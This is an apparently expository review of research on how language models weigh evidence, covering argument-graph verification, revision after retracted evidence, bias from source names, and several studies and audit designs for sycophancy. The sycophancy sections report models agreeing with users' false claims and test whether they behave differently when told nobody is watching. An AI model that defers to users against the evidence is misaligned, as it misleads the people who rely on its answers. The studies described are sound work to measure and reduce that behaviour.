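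Suppose the model labels C as contradicting the claim instead. C then attacks the claim directly, like a rebutting passage. Because attacks between passages go both ways, A also attacks C, although a trial's result is no reason to doubt a report about its instruments. A and C end up equally strong, the claim stays at 0.5, and ArgRAG counts a tie as "true". Comparing the passages before discarding any, and making attacks go only one way, would fix much of this. Zhu and colleagues didn't test undercutting passages separately, so how often these errors occur is unknown.

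### What the graph explains

ArgRAG's graph is a faithful explanation in one strong sense, because the system computed the verdict from it. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, or change an arrow and see how that affects the verdict. A model's explanation of its own answer isn't guaranteed to reflect how the model reached it.

Several other systems make decisions this way. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) has the model write its own arguments for and against a claim instead of retrieving them. *ARBITRA* (2026), which identifies attackers' techniques in cybersecurity reports, builds a graph for each finding its expert models disagree on.

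The guarantee applies only after the graph is built. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) calls this guarantee procedural faithfulness and notes that the arguments may be incomplete or incorrect. Even people find it hard to agree on the arrows between arguments. When Cunningham and colleagues had experts label pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither, the experts agreed on 76.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched their final labels on 74 percent. The graph also doesn't record why the model chose a label. A model that already believed a claim might have been quicker to label a passage as supporting it.

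The graph also doesn't show how the same model would use the passages if it answered freely. In Zhu and colleagues' results on the health claims, GPT-4.1 mini was right 67.0 percent of the time when it read ten passages and answered, and ArgRAG was right 89.8 percent of the time with the same model and number of passages. The two procedures must therefore have given different verdicts on at least 22.8 percent of the claims. For those claims, even a reasonable-looking ArgRAG graph would be a wrong account of the model's free answer.

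An auditor can still use a graph as a statement of what the passages warrant and compare it with the effects of deleting passages from the model's input. Strengths and log-odds are on different scales, so the auditor should mainly compare whether each effect is positive, negative or absent. In the first graph, deleting E lowers the claim's strength considerably. If deleting E leaves the model's verdict unchanged, the model may not have used the letter, may have given no weight to the notice about the instruments, or may have relied on what it learned about the drug in training.

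## Whether models respond correctly to rebutting and undercutting evidence

An attribution method can tell undercutting passages from rebutting ones only if the model itself treats them differently. Suppose a model reads C, the notice that the instruments in trial A were faulty. It could respond in at least three ways, which have different effects on the log-odds of "the drug works":

| Response to C | Effect of C without A | Effect of C with A |
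|---|---|---|
| The model stops relying on A | 0 | −2.2 |
| The model counts C as evidence against the drug | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| The model keeps relying on A | 0 | 0 |

If the model knows nothing else about the drug, only the first response is correct. In the second case, the interaction test would give C the profile of a rebutting passage, which would accurately describe a model that had misunderstood C. In the third case, the model may have failed to recognize that C discredits A, or recognized it and not acted on it. Deleting passages can't distinguish these two failures, but an experimenter can do so by also showing the model A and C on their own and asking whether anything is wrong with the trial.

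### Losing a reason without losing the answer

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, published in November 2026, Park, Lim and Choi tested ten open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each test has two stages:

1. The model reads some evidence and answers a question.
2. A new message withdraws part of the evidence and repeats the question. The model answers again, with the whole conversation, including its first answer, still in its context.

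In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one case, S has priority and a score of 837, while X scores 774 and U scores less. When a second message withdraws S's priority, S is still the right choice because S also has the highest score. A matching version swaps the scores of S and another candidate, so the right choice changes when the priority is withdrawn.

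The models almost always answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should stay the same.

In their written reasons, two Gemma models stated the rule correctly but then chose X for having "the highest score at 774", so they had apparently dropped S from the comparison. A model that always dropped S would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. OLMo-3-7B was right 98.9 percent of the time when the answer should change and 0.2 percent when it should stay. The 93.1 percent is therefore weak evidence that the models weighed the scores again. Many of them treated the loss of one reason for choosing S as a reason *against* choosing S, which is the second response in the table above.

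Three other tasks use existing datasets. In bAbI, the model has to work out where a person is after a series of movements, and in FOLIO and ProofWriter, whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
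|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

A similar shortcut works on the two logic tasks, because the correct new answer is always "Unknown". On FOLIO, the models scored 81.3 percent on the questions whose answer should change, compared with 63.1 percent before the withdrawal, which suggests that they often said "Unknown" just because something had been withdrawn. The 500 FOLIO test cases are variations on only 24 original problems, so these figures are less certain than the number of cases implies. Some answers also didn't match the model's own reasoning. On one ProofWriter problem, Qwen3-32B wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" and then answered "False".

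Two less troubling explanations are possible. A model could misread "Withdraw the statement 'S has priority'" as an instruction to withdraw S, or it could take a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. But the misreading explanation doesn't apply to the logic tasks, and the repeated-question explanation doesn't fit the results on bAbI, where the models had more trouble giving up an outdated answer than keeping a correct one.

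Results also varied widely around the average. When the right candidate stayed the same, Qwen3-32B was correct 97.8 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1 percent, but Qwen3-14B only 17.1 percent. On FOLIO, even Qwen3-32B fell from 82.2 to 40.8 percent when the answer should stay the same. None of the ten models is a frontier model, so stronger models may well handle the simple task and still have trouble with harder ones.

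Park and colleagues tried three remedies. Letting the model write a brief reason first helped on every task, as the table shows. Instructions helped much less. Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, had by far the largest effect. When the test problems were of the kind the same five models had trained on, their accuracy on answers that should stay rose by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. But training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points. The models can evidently learn to keep an answer that still has support, though much of what they learned may have been specific to each task.

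### Finding where an argument fails

The models in that study were told which piece of evidence to disregard. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a model can find the weak point without being told. A program generates sets of facts, rules and priorities in abstract symbols, so a model can't rely on knowledge of the world to answer. A symbolic engine then works out which claims stand, and the program discards any problem that lacks the intended structure. As a check, the researchers ran a second, independently written engine on 11,400 sets of facts and rules, and it gave every claim the same status as the first. The benchmark has 1,440 problems across 12 tasks and 15 levels. Later levels include, for example, longer chains of inference and more attacks that affect each other.

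In one task, the model receives a claim that isn't justified and must find every point at which its support fails. For each point, the model must name the attacker and say whether it attacks a premise, an inference or a conclusion. In one problem, the denial of a premise defeats the first of three lines of support, an attack on a rule defeats the second, and a stronger rule with the opposite conclusion defeats the third. In some problems, the model must also explain why an attacker survives a counterattack. In the drug example, this would be like explaining why C still discredits A after someone has shown that E, the letter clearing the instruments, is a forgery.

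The table shows results for seven of the 18 models, each at its best setting. An answer is fully correct only if it has no mistakes. The partial score, out of 100, gives credit for each attack that the model finds and assigns the right type. The last two columns give the percentage of fully correct answers across all 12 tasks combined.

| Model | Locating attacks, fully correct | Locating attacks, partial score | All tasks, levels 1–5 | All tasks, levels 11–15 |
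|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.5% | 93.6 | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.8% | 94.1 | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.8% | 88.2 | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.0% | 92.3 | 50.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.0% | 64.0 | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20.0% | 53.1 | 40.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.2% | 26.1 | 10.2% | 0.4% |

The strongest models find most of the attacks and classify them correctly, but they still make at least one mistake in about four out of ten problems. In another task, models must identify which claims change status after an update, which is closer to acting on an attack than to finding it. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 86.7 percent of those problems fully correct, and GPT-OSS 120B got 5.0 percent. Deveci and colleagues tested recent commercial Gemini models, but no Claude models or commercial OpenAI models.

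These scores probably overstate how well the same models would recognize an undercutting passage in ordinary prose. The notation names every rule and the prompt explains how to record each type of attack, whereas an ordinary notice about faulty instruments doesn't name the rule it undercuts.

Training has a limited effect here too. Deveci and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on fresh problems, using the engine's verdicts as the reward. Its share of fully correct answers on new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent, with most of the gain coming from tasks that involve constructing an attack or a defense. On Belief-R, an existing test of whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence arrives, the score stayed at about 50, and the model almost never revised a conclusion when it should have, either before or after training.

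This is the opposite of the main mistake Park and colleagues found. One possible reason is that their second message contains an explicit withdrawal, while in Belief-R the model must infer that the new information weakens the old conclusion. If so, models may be responding more to the explicit withdrawal than to what it implies. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

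### Spotting a flaw and trusting the source anyway

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open 32-billion-parameter models. The commercial models were at or near the frontier in late 2025 and early 2026 but have since been replaced by newer ones.

Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates of the same quantity, then gave an estimate of its own. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, presented an estimate in one of six ways:

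- as a bare claim
- with a suitable method and valid statistics
- with a suitable method and no statistics
- with a suitable method and impossible statistics
- with an unsuitable method, described in technical jargon, with or without statistics.

The experiment is factorial, meaning that it tests every combination of the features it varies. The six presentations, 24 combinations of high and low estimates, eight combinations of disclosed conflicts of interest and two descriptions of the senior colleague make 6 × 24 × 8 × 2 = 2,304 conditions.

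The impossible statistics work like C, except that nobody points out the problem. In the retention chat, the analyst reports a rate of 75 percent among 2,400 customers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. The standard formula gives a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points either way, so the reported interval is more than 50 times too narrow. This is a reason to distrust the analyst's report, but it doesn't suggest that the true rate is higher or lower. The other two flaws take more expertise to spot. The advertising result has a *p*-value of 0.00003, although a test that compares all 3,432 ways of dividing 14 regions into two equal groups can't produce one below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease estimate relies on a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too noisy to correlate that well.

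To measure a source's influence, Pradhan and Goley compared the model's average estimate when that source was positive and when it was negative, with everything else balanced:

$$\Delta_s = \big|\,m_s^{+} - m_s^{-}\,\big|,$$

where $m_s^{+}$ and $m_s^{-}$ are the two averages for source $s$. The analyst's share is the analyst's $\Delta$ divided by the total for all four sources, so equal weighting would give 25 percent. These are the average shares across the six models:

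| Analyst's presentation | Retention | Advertising | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Unsuitable method | 30% | 39% | 48% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

An unsuitable method gave the analyst little or no more influence than a bare claim, except in the disease chat. Impossible statistics gave the analyst less influence than valid ones only in the retention chat, and even there they gave more than no statistics. In the other two chats, they gave the analyst slightly more influence than valid ones.

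The models could often identify these flaws when shown only the analyst's message and told to review its statistics. They criticized every message in that test, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that named the specific problem. All six models identified the narrow interval at least 95 percent of the time. Five identified the implausible correlation at least 75 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20 percent of the time. No model identified the impossible *p*-value more than 23 percent of the time. The models therefore failed in the advertising chat mostly because they didn't recognize the flaw, whereas in the retention chat they were able to recognize it but didn't use that ability.

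In their written reasoning in the retention chat, five of the models questioned the analyst's interval in only 12 to 29 percent of cases. Even when they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. In one case, the other sources put retention at about 82 percent and the analyst put it at 49 percent. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval "seems unrealistically precise" and then settled on an estimate of 52 to 55 percent. The midpoint of that range is 86 percent of the way from the other sources' figure to the analyst's.

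A model might shift its estimate toward a precise number even if it doesn't treat the source as credible. To check this, Pradhan and Goley also asked which source the model would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. When the analyst was the only dissenter and gave impossible statistics, the models chose the analyst 76 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 7 to 36 percent for a bare claim, so they apparently did treat the analyst as credible.

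Asking the models to check the numbers had mixed results. In the next table, 1 means the model adopted the estimate of an analyst who disagreed with all the other sources, and 0 means it followed those other sources. "Check" is an instruction to verify that each source's statistics are consistent, and "checklist" is an instruction that lists the exact tests to apply.

| Model | Impossible statistics: no instruction / check / checklist | Valid statistics: no instruction / check / checklist |
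|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.55 / 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce blanket skepticism, because every model that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. That seems too strong for Opus 4.5, whose reliance fell by 0.24 on impossible statistics but only 0.05 on valid ones when it was given the simple instruction to check. The conclusion fits the smaller models better, since Haiku 4.5 and the two open models gained little or nothing from either instruction.

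For the two open models, the problem may start before any decision about whom to trust. When the analyst's message appeared alone, a simple classifier could tell from the models' internal states whether the statistics were valid, but its accuracy dropped to about chance when the message was part of the four-source chat. These models may not have checked the numbers while combining sources, although the information could still have been there in a form that the classifier couldn't detect.

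### When only the name of the source changes

In Pollock's example, a warning that Herbert is incompetent undercuts his testimony about swans. The same warning wouldn't undercut an argument if the reader could check every step. Several experiments attach different names to the same text to test whether models respect this difference.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarizes Loi's preregistered study, in which five chat models and one automatic evaluator produced 2,976 ratings of the strength of six short policy arguments. The models nearly always rated each combination of text and source in a separate conversation. The table shows the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol, a recent commercial model, for two arguments about US AI policy. CODEPINK is an antiwar group.

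| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The interaction is (0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301. A general preference for one group would have shifted both of its ratings by about the same amount, and a difference in quality between the texts would have affected both groups alike, so neither can explain why the name mattered much more for one argument than for the other. Loi suggests that the model rates an argument lower when its supposed author would be unlikely to make it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed interactions above 0.05 on German and Swiss topics, but GPT-4o stayed below that level throughout. The study included no unsigned texts, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the other name raised it.

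A surprising author can lower or raise a model's rating of an argument. In Loi's earlier and less controlled tests, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.60 when the supposed author was a Social Democrat, and noted the mismatch with that party's usual position. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to a politician known for fiscal conservatism, explaining that such a change of mind made the argument more credible. That can be sensible when a reader has to take someone's word, since people seldom speak against their own side without a reason. But the change of mind was made up for the experiment, and in both cases the model's score for the argument included a judgment about its author.

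An earlier experiment, in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found similar effects in four models. Loi reports that agreement with one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when the statement had no named source and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China".

Labels on documents also affect which document a model prefers, at least for small models. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested the open model Gemma 4 by adding a header that presented one of two competing documents as authoritative. The header shifted the model's preference by 0.315 on the study's scale when the documents had the same wording, and by 0.153 when their wording differed. The second result is uncertain because its 95 percent interval includes zero. Both results come from only 13 pairs of words.

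A label can change how a model rates an answer without changing whether the model corrects it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own, but they corrected wrong earlier answers every time, whatever the label. The errors may have been too obvious for a label to make a difference, so the comparison needs repeating with mistakes that models sometimes miss.

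## What attribution can show in an audit for sycophancy

Suppose a model is unsure whether a drug works. A user writes "I think it works", and the model agrees. Deleting the remark would change the answer, but that alone doesn't make the answer sycophantic, because an opinion can be evidence. If users are right about such questions 60 percent of the time, the remark should multiply the odds that the drug works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, raising the log-odds by about 0.4. A model whose log-odds rise by 2.2 has given the remark far too much weight.

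Attribution can estimate the 2.2. The 0.4 has to come from somewhere else, and researchers disagree about where.

### What an opinion is worth

The easiest standard to apply is whether the user's claim is true. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classifies agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true one as genuine, and considers only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. But this standard would count a model that repeated whatever users told it as genuinely agreeing whenever a user was right.

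Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, instead chose 349 claims on which users are unlikely to know anything that a model doesn't, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence. The user's opinion should then count for almost nothing. Two language-model judges estimated how much belief in the claim each prompt expressed ($v$) and how much the model's answer expressed ($c$). For each claim, the researchers fitted a line on the log-odds scale:

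$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(v).$$

The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$ times 100, so a score of 20 means the answer moves a fifth as far as the user's attitude. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. When the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim, the scores rose to 19 and 70, although the researchers kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. All 18 models scored higher on tasks. Botas and colleagues warn that a model with rigid beliefs could score well and still fail to respond to real evidence.

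Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) accept in *BASIL* that the user's opinion is evidence and use other people's opinions as a control. A model first estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a certain way. The experimenters then add that a named person expects this outcome, and in a third version they replace the name with "I". The table shows the average changes in log-odds for four of the models.

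| Model | Shift when a third party holds the belief | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

GPT-4o mini's answers shifted almost as much in response to a stranger's opinion as to the user's, while Llama 3.2 1B's shifted only in response to the user's. Using a stranger's opinion as a control detects special treatment of the user well, but a model that gave everyone's opinion too much weight would pass.

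Atwell and colleagues therefore add a second test. They ask the model for its prior probability for an outcome and for the likelihood of the evidence with and without that outcome, then use Bayes' rule to compute what the model should conclude. When a model had adjusted its estimate too much in response to the evidence, the user's opinion usually increased the error. When it had adjusted too little, the opinion tended to reduce the error, but only by accident.

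### Which part of the prompt drove the answer

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, used attribution to study deference directly. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, a short biography of an invented expert, and the expert's claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. They collected 25,650 responses from five models of about 8 billion parameters each, using 285 questions, three wrong answers per question and six arrangements of the text. They counted a response as sycophantic if it gave the expert's answer and as resistant if it gave the correct one.

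They scored every token with integrated gradients, which divide the score of the chosen answer among the words of the prompt. Their Authority Share Index (ASI) is the share of positive attribution that falls on the text about the expert:

$$\mathrm{ASI} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{authority}} \max(0, A(t))}{\sum_{t \in \text{authority}} \max(0, A(t)) + \sum_{t \in \text{question}} \max(0, A(t))}.$$

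Here $A(t)$ is the score of token $t$, and "authority" covers the biography and the claim. An ASI of 0.5 means the authority text and the question contributed equally. The index leaves out the surrounding framing text, partly because opening tokens can get very high scores regardless of their content. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 37 percent of responses.

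The average ASI was higher for sycophantic responses than for resistant ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. The largest gap, in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct, was 1.74 standard deviations.

Part of this result follows from the choice of attribution target. The index is computed for whichever answer the model gave. In a sycophantic response, that is the letter the expert named, so the claim is expected to score highly. In a resistant response, it is a different letter. If the claim made that letter less likely, its tokens would tend to get negative scores, which the formula replaces with zero. A model whose answer the claim nearly changed could therefore have the same low ASI as one the claim did not affect. A contrastive target, which compares the expert's answer with the correct one, would put sycophantic and resistant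 responses on the same scale.

The definition of a sycophantic response is also broad, since it includes cases where the model would have chosen the expert's wrong answer anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues also divided the expert's share between the claim and the biography. In four of the five models, the claim made up more of that share in sycophantic responses than in resistant ones, and they conclude that models respond to assertive claims rather than to credentials. The scores can't fully establish this, because a professorship at Stanford has no bearing on whether the answer is A or B. It should instead change how much the professor's claim counts, which is an interaction, like undercutting but in the opposite direction. Changing the credentials and checking whether the claim's effect changes would test for this interaction.

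*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a test of this kind, with the user as the supposed expert. Models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average. Presenting the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced student changed the rate by at most 4.4 percent for any model. So these models largely disregarded the user's expertise. This result is better evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion than the token scores.

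Nguyen and colleagues also used the same attribution scores to reduce sycophancy. They removed the five highest-scoring tokens from sycophantic prompts, averaged the resulting changes in the model's internal state, and used that average to adjust the model while it answered. In the best case, the rate of sycophantic responses fell from 96.1 to 25.1 percent. But random guessing among four options would also produce a rate of 25 percent. A model that ignored the expert and got 70 percent of the questions right would match the expert only 10 percent of the time, because each question has three versions and the expert chooses a different wrong answer in each. The adjustment may have damaged the models' knowledge as well as reduced their deference.

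### Negative scores that aren't counter-evidence

About half of the 2.44 million tokens in this study had negative scores, meaning that they pushed against the answer the model gave. The most negative tokens in sycophantic responses were overwhelmingly punctuation marks, function words such as "the" and "of", and formatting. None of the five models had a meaningful word about the expert or the subject among its 25 most negative tokens. If negative scores identified counter-evidence, these tokens should have included words from the question that count against the expert's answer.

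Nguyen and colleagues also tried an index that keeps the negative scores and uses net totals. It can give extreme values when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Suppose the expert's text has scores of +4 and −3, and the question has +3 and −3.9. The net totals are 1 and −0.9, so the expert's share is 1/0.1, or 1,000 percent, while the positive-only index gives a reasonable 4/7. Across 75 configurations, the positive-only index distinguished sycophantic from resistant responses significantly in 57, and the net index did so in 31.

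This is a good reason not to read a list of negative tokens as a list of objections, but it is weaker evidence about whole passages. None of the prompts contained a passage arguing against the expert, so there was little counter-evidence to find. A sentence's effect is also the sum of its tokens' effects, which could be clearly negative even if no single word stood out. An auditor who wants to know whether a passage worked against the user's opinion should delete the passage and measure the change.

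### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a claim while keeping its content fixed. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, which another model had picked as the most plausible mistake. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, an unnamed acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or other reference work, several agreeing sources, or a lookup tool. They tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5).

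The models adopted the false answer from every kind of source. They did so far more often when it came from credible outside sources than from the user, and more often when it came from the user than from the acquaintance. When the user reported that a tool had returned the answer, most models shifted toward it nearly as much as when they had called the tool themselves.

The models also followed a source more often when the researchers described it as more accurate. The stated accuracy was 20, 50 or 90 percent. Most of these questions have ten options, so even the 20 percent source beats guessing. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine options, its choice of an option multiplies the odds of that option over any one rival by 0.2/(0.8/9), or 2.25. For the 50 and 90 percent sources, the factors are 9 and 81. A model that favored its own answer by 50 to 1 should therefore switch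 only for the 90 percent source. The reported adoption rates show that models adjust in the right direction, but not whether they adjust by the right amount.

In another test, the user and an outside source each endorsed a different wrong answer in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer usually switched to the one from whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

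In the comparison that matters most for audits, Shapira and colleagues measured how often each model adopted a suggestion that conflicted with its first answer. In half the cases, the first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so adopting it was an improvement.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
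| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

A test that included only the user would rank Opus 5 as much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 was also much less willing to accept a correction, and it distinguished less between a bare opinion and a trustworthy source.

Opus 5 may simply have held its first answers more firmly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to separate firmness from influence. The gap is the model's log-odds for its own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much of that gap the suggestion removes:

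$$\text{push} = \text{gap without the suggestion} - \text{gap with the suggestion}.$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the remark's push toward it is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A push of 3 overturns an answer that leads by 2 but not one that leads by 5, even though the remark has the same weight in both cases. Adoption rates depend on both the push and the lead, so a confident model can look less sycophantic than it is.

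### Approval-seeking or updating?

Shapira and colleagues see sycophantic deference as a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which models revise answers in light of new information. They think the usual explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. In that explanation, models learn to seek approval because developers train them on human ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

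To test the role of approval, they told models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they said the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. Separate checks confirmed that the models could identify who would read the answer and use that information when it mattered.

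This makes deliberate flattery an unlikely explanation for these answers, but it doesn't rule out that the habit came from approval. A model that learned to agree because people rewarded agreement could keep agreeing even when told that nobody is watching.

Some results fit the approval account better because they show a model agreeing more when the prompt is friendly, and a friendly tone isn't evidence for a claim. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 93 percent of the time on topics that invited sycophancy when the prompt sounded like a casual chat with a friend, compared with 5 percent under neutral framing and 2 percent under expert framing.

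Studies of training also give mixed results. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model, meaning one that has had only the first stage, already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But the base models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, whereas every later version did. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 versions of 30 models and found that both behaviors usually appeared before the later stages. Yao and colleagues let models answer factual questions themselves, whereas Huang and Cai mostly used moral judgments and wrote the model's first answer for it. A model may defend an answer less if it did not write it.

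The two accounts may therefore describe different behaviors. A model that follows a stated claim seems mostly to be updating on it, but giving it too much weight. Abandoning an answer because someone asks "Are you sure?" looks more like compliance, since the question contains no claim to update on and little evidence.

### Tracing an opinion inside the model

Research on models' internal workings supports this division. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each question: a plain one, one in which the user endorsed a wrong option, and one with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped. The second and third versions both change the letter the model gives, but only the second contains an opinion.

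They copied internal states from the plain version into the other two, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying began to undo the effect of the opinion around layer 12, but began to undo the effect of swapped letters only at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion had therefore reached the point where the model forms its answer before it had retrieved one.

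A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly changed accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the model answered in its own words, when the opinion came in a second message, and when the user described the answer without naming it, as in "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. With a bare "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were. Several of the other heads encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

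These heads show how an opinion reaches the answer, but not whether the model should have given it that much weight. The experiments used only false opinions from users, and accuracy on plain questions can't show whether the model would still accept a correct statement from an expert.

Shapira and colleagues tested for that side effect in a related experiment on two small open models. For each weight $w$, one of the numbers that a model learns in training, they estimated how much less likely setting it to zero would make sycophantic answers. The estimate is $-w\,\partial \ell / \partial w$, where $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of those answers. They protected weights that mattered for ordinary tasks and, from the rest, set the 1,000 with the highest estimates to zero, out of billions of weights in total. No example used to choose the weights mentioned an outside source. The table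 gives the average shift in log-odds toward the asserted answer.

| Assertion | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User, correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

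In the Llama model, the influence of users' wrong answers fell by 35 percent, but the influence of correct answers from reliable sources fell by 53 percent. In the Qwen model, the influence of users' wrong answers fell by 42 percent and that of correct answers from reliable sources by only 25 percent. Both models performed about as well as the originals on general tests, so those tests would not have revealed the reduced influence of correct answers. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size left sycophancy almost unchanged.

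When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were also in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent. Deference to users and useful updating therefore depend on some of the same weights, but perhaps not all, so there is some hope of reducing deference without reducing useful updating.

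### An audit that undercuts the opinion

These studies suggest an audit design, though it is inferred from their results and is not an established procedure. The auditor keeps the user's claim fixed, changes who holds it, and adds a remark that undercuts it, such as "I am only guessing". The auditor then measures how far the opinion shifts the log-odds of "the drug works" over "the drug doesn't work", with and without the remark. This is the interaction test, with the opinion as the evidence and the remark as the undercutting passage.

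It is hard to estimate how often users are right about drugs, and therefore how much weight their opinions deserve. The remark that an opinion is a pure guess avoids this problem, because a pure guess provides no evidence and any influence it still has is excessive.

Suppose users and strangers are right 60 percent of the time and specialists 90 percent. The table shows the shifts an ideal reader would make and four other patterns an auditor might find.

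| Pattern | User | User, guessing | Stranger | Stranger, guessing | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Overrates opinions but heeds the remark | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Follows any claim | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Favors the user | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Hardly moves for anyone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

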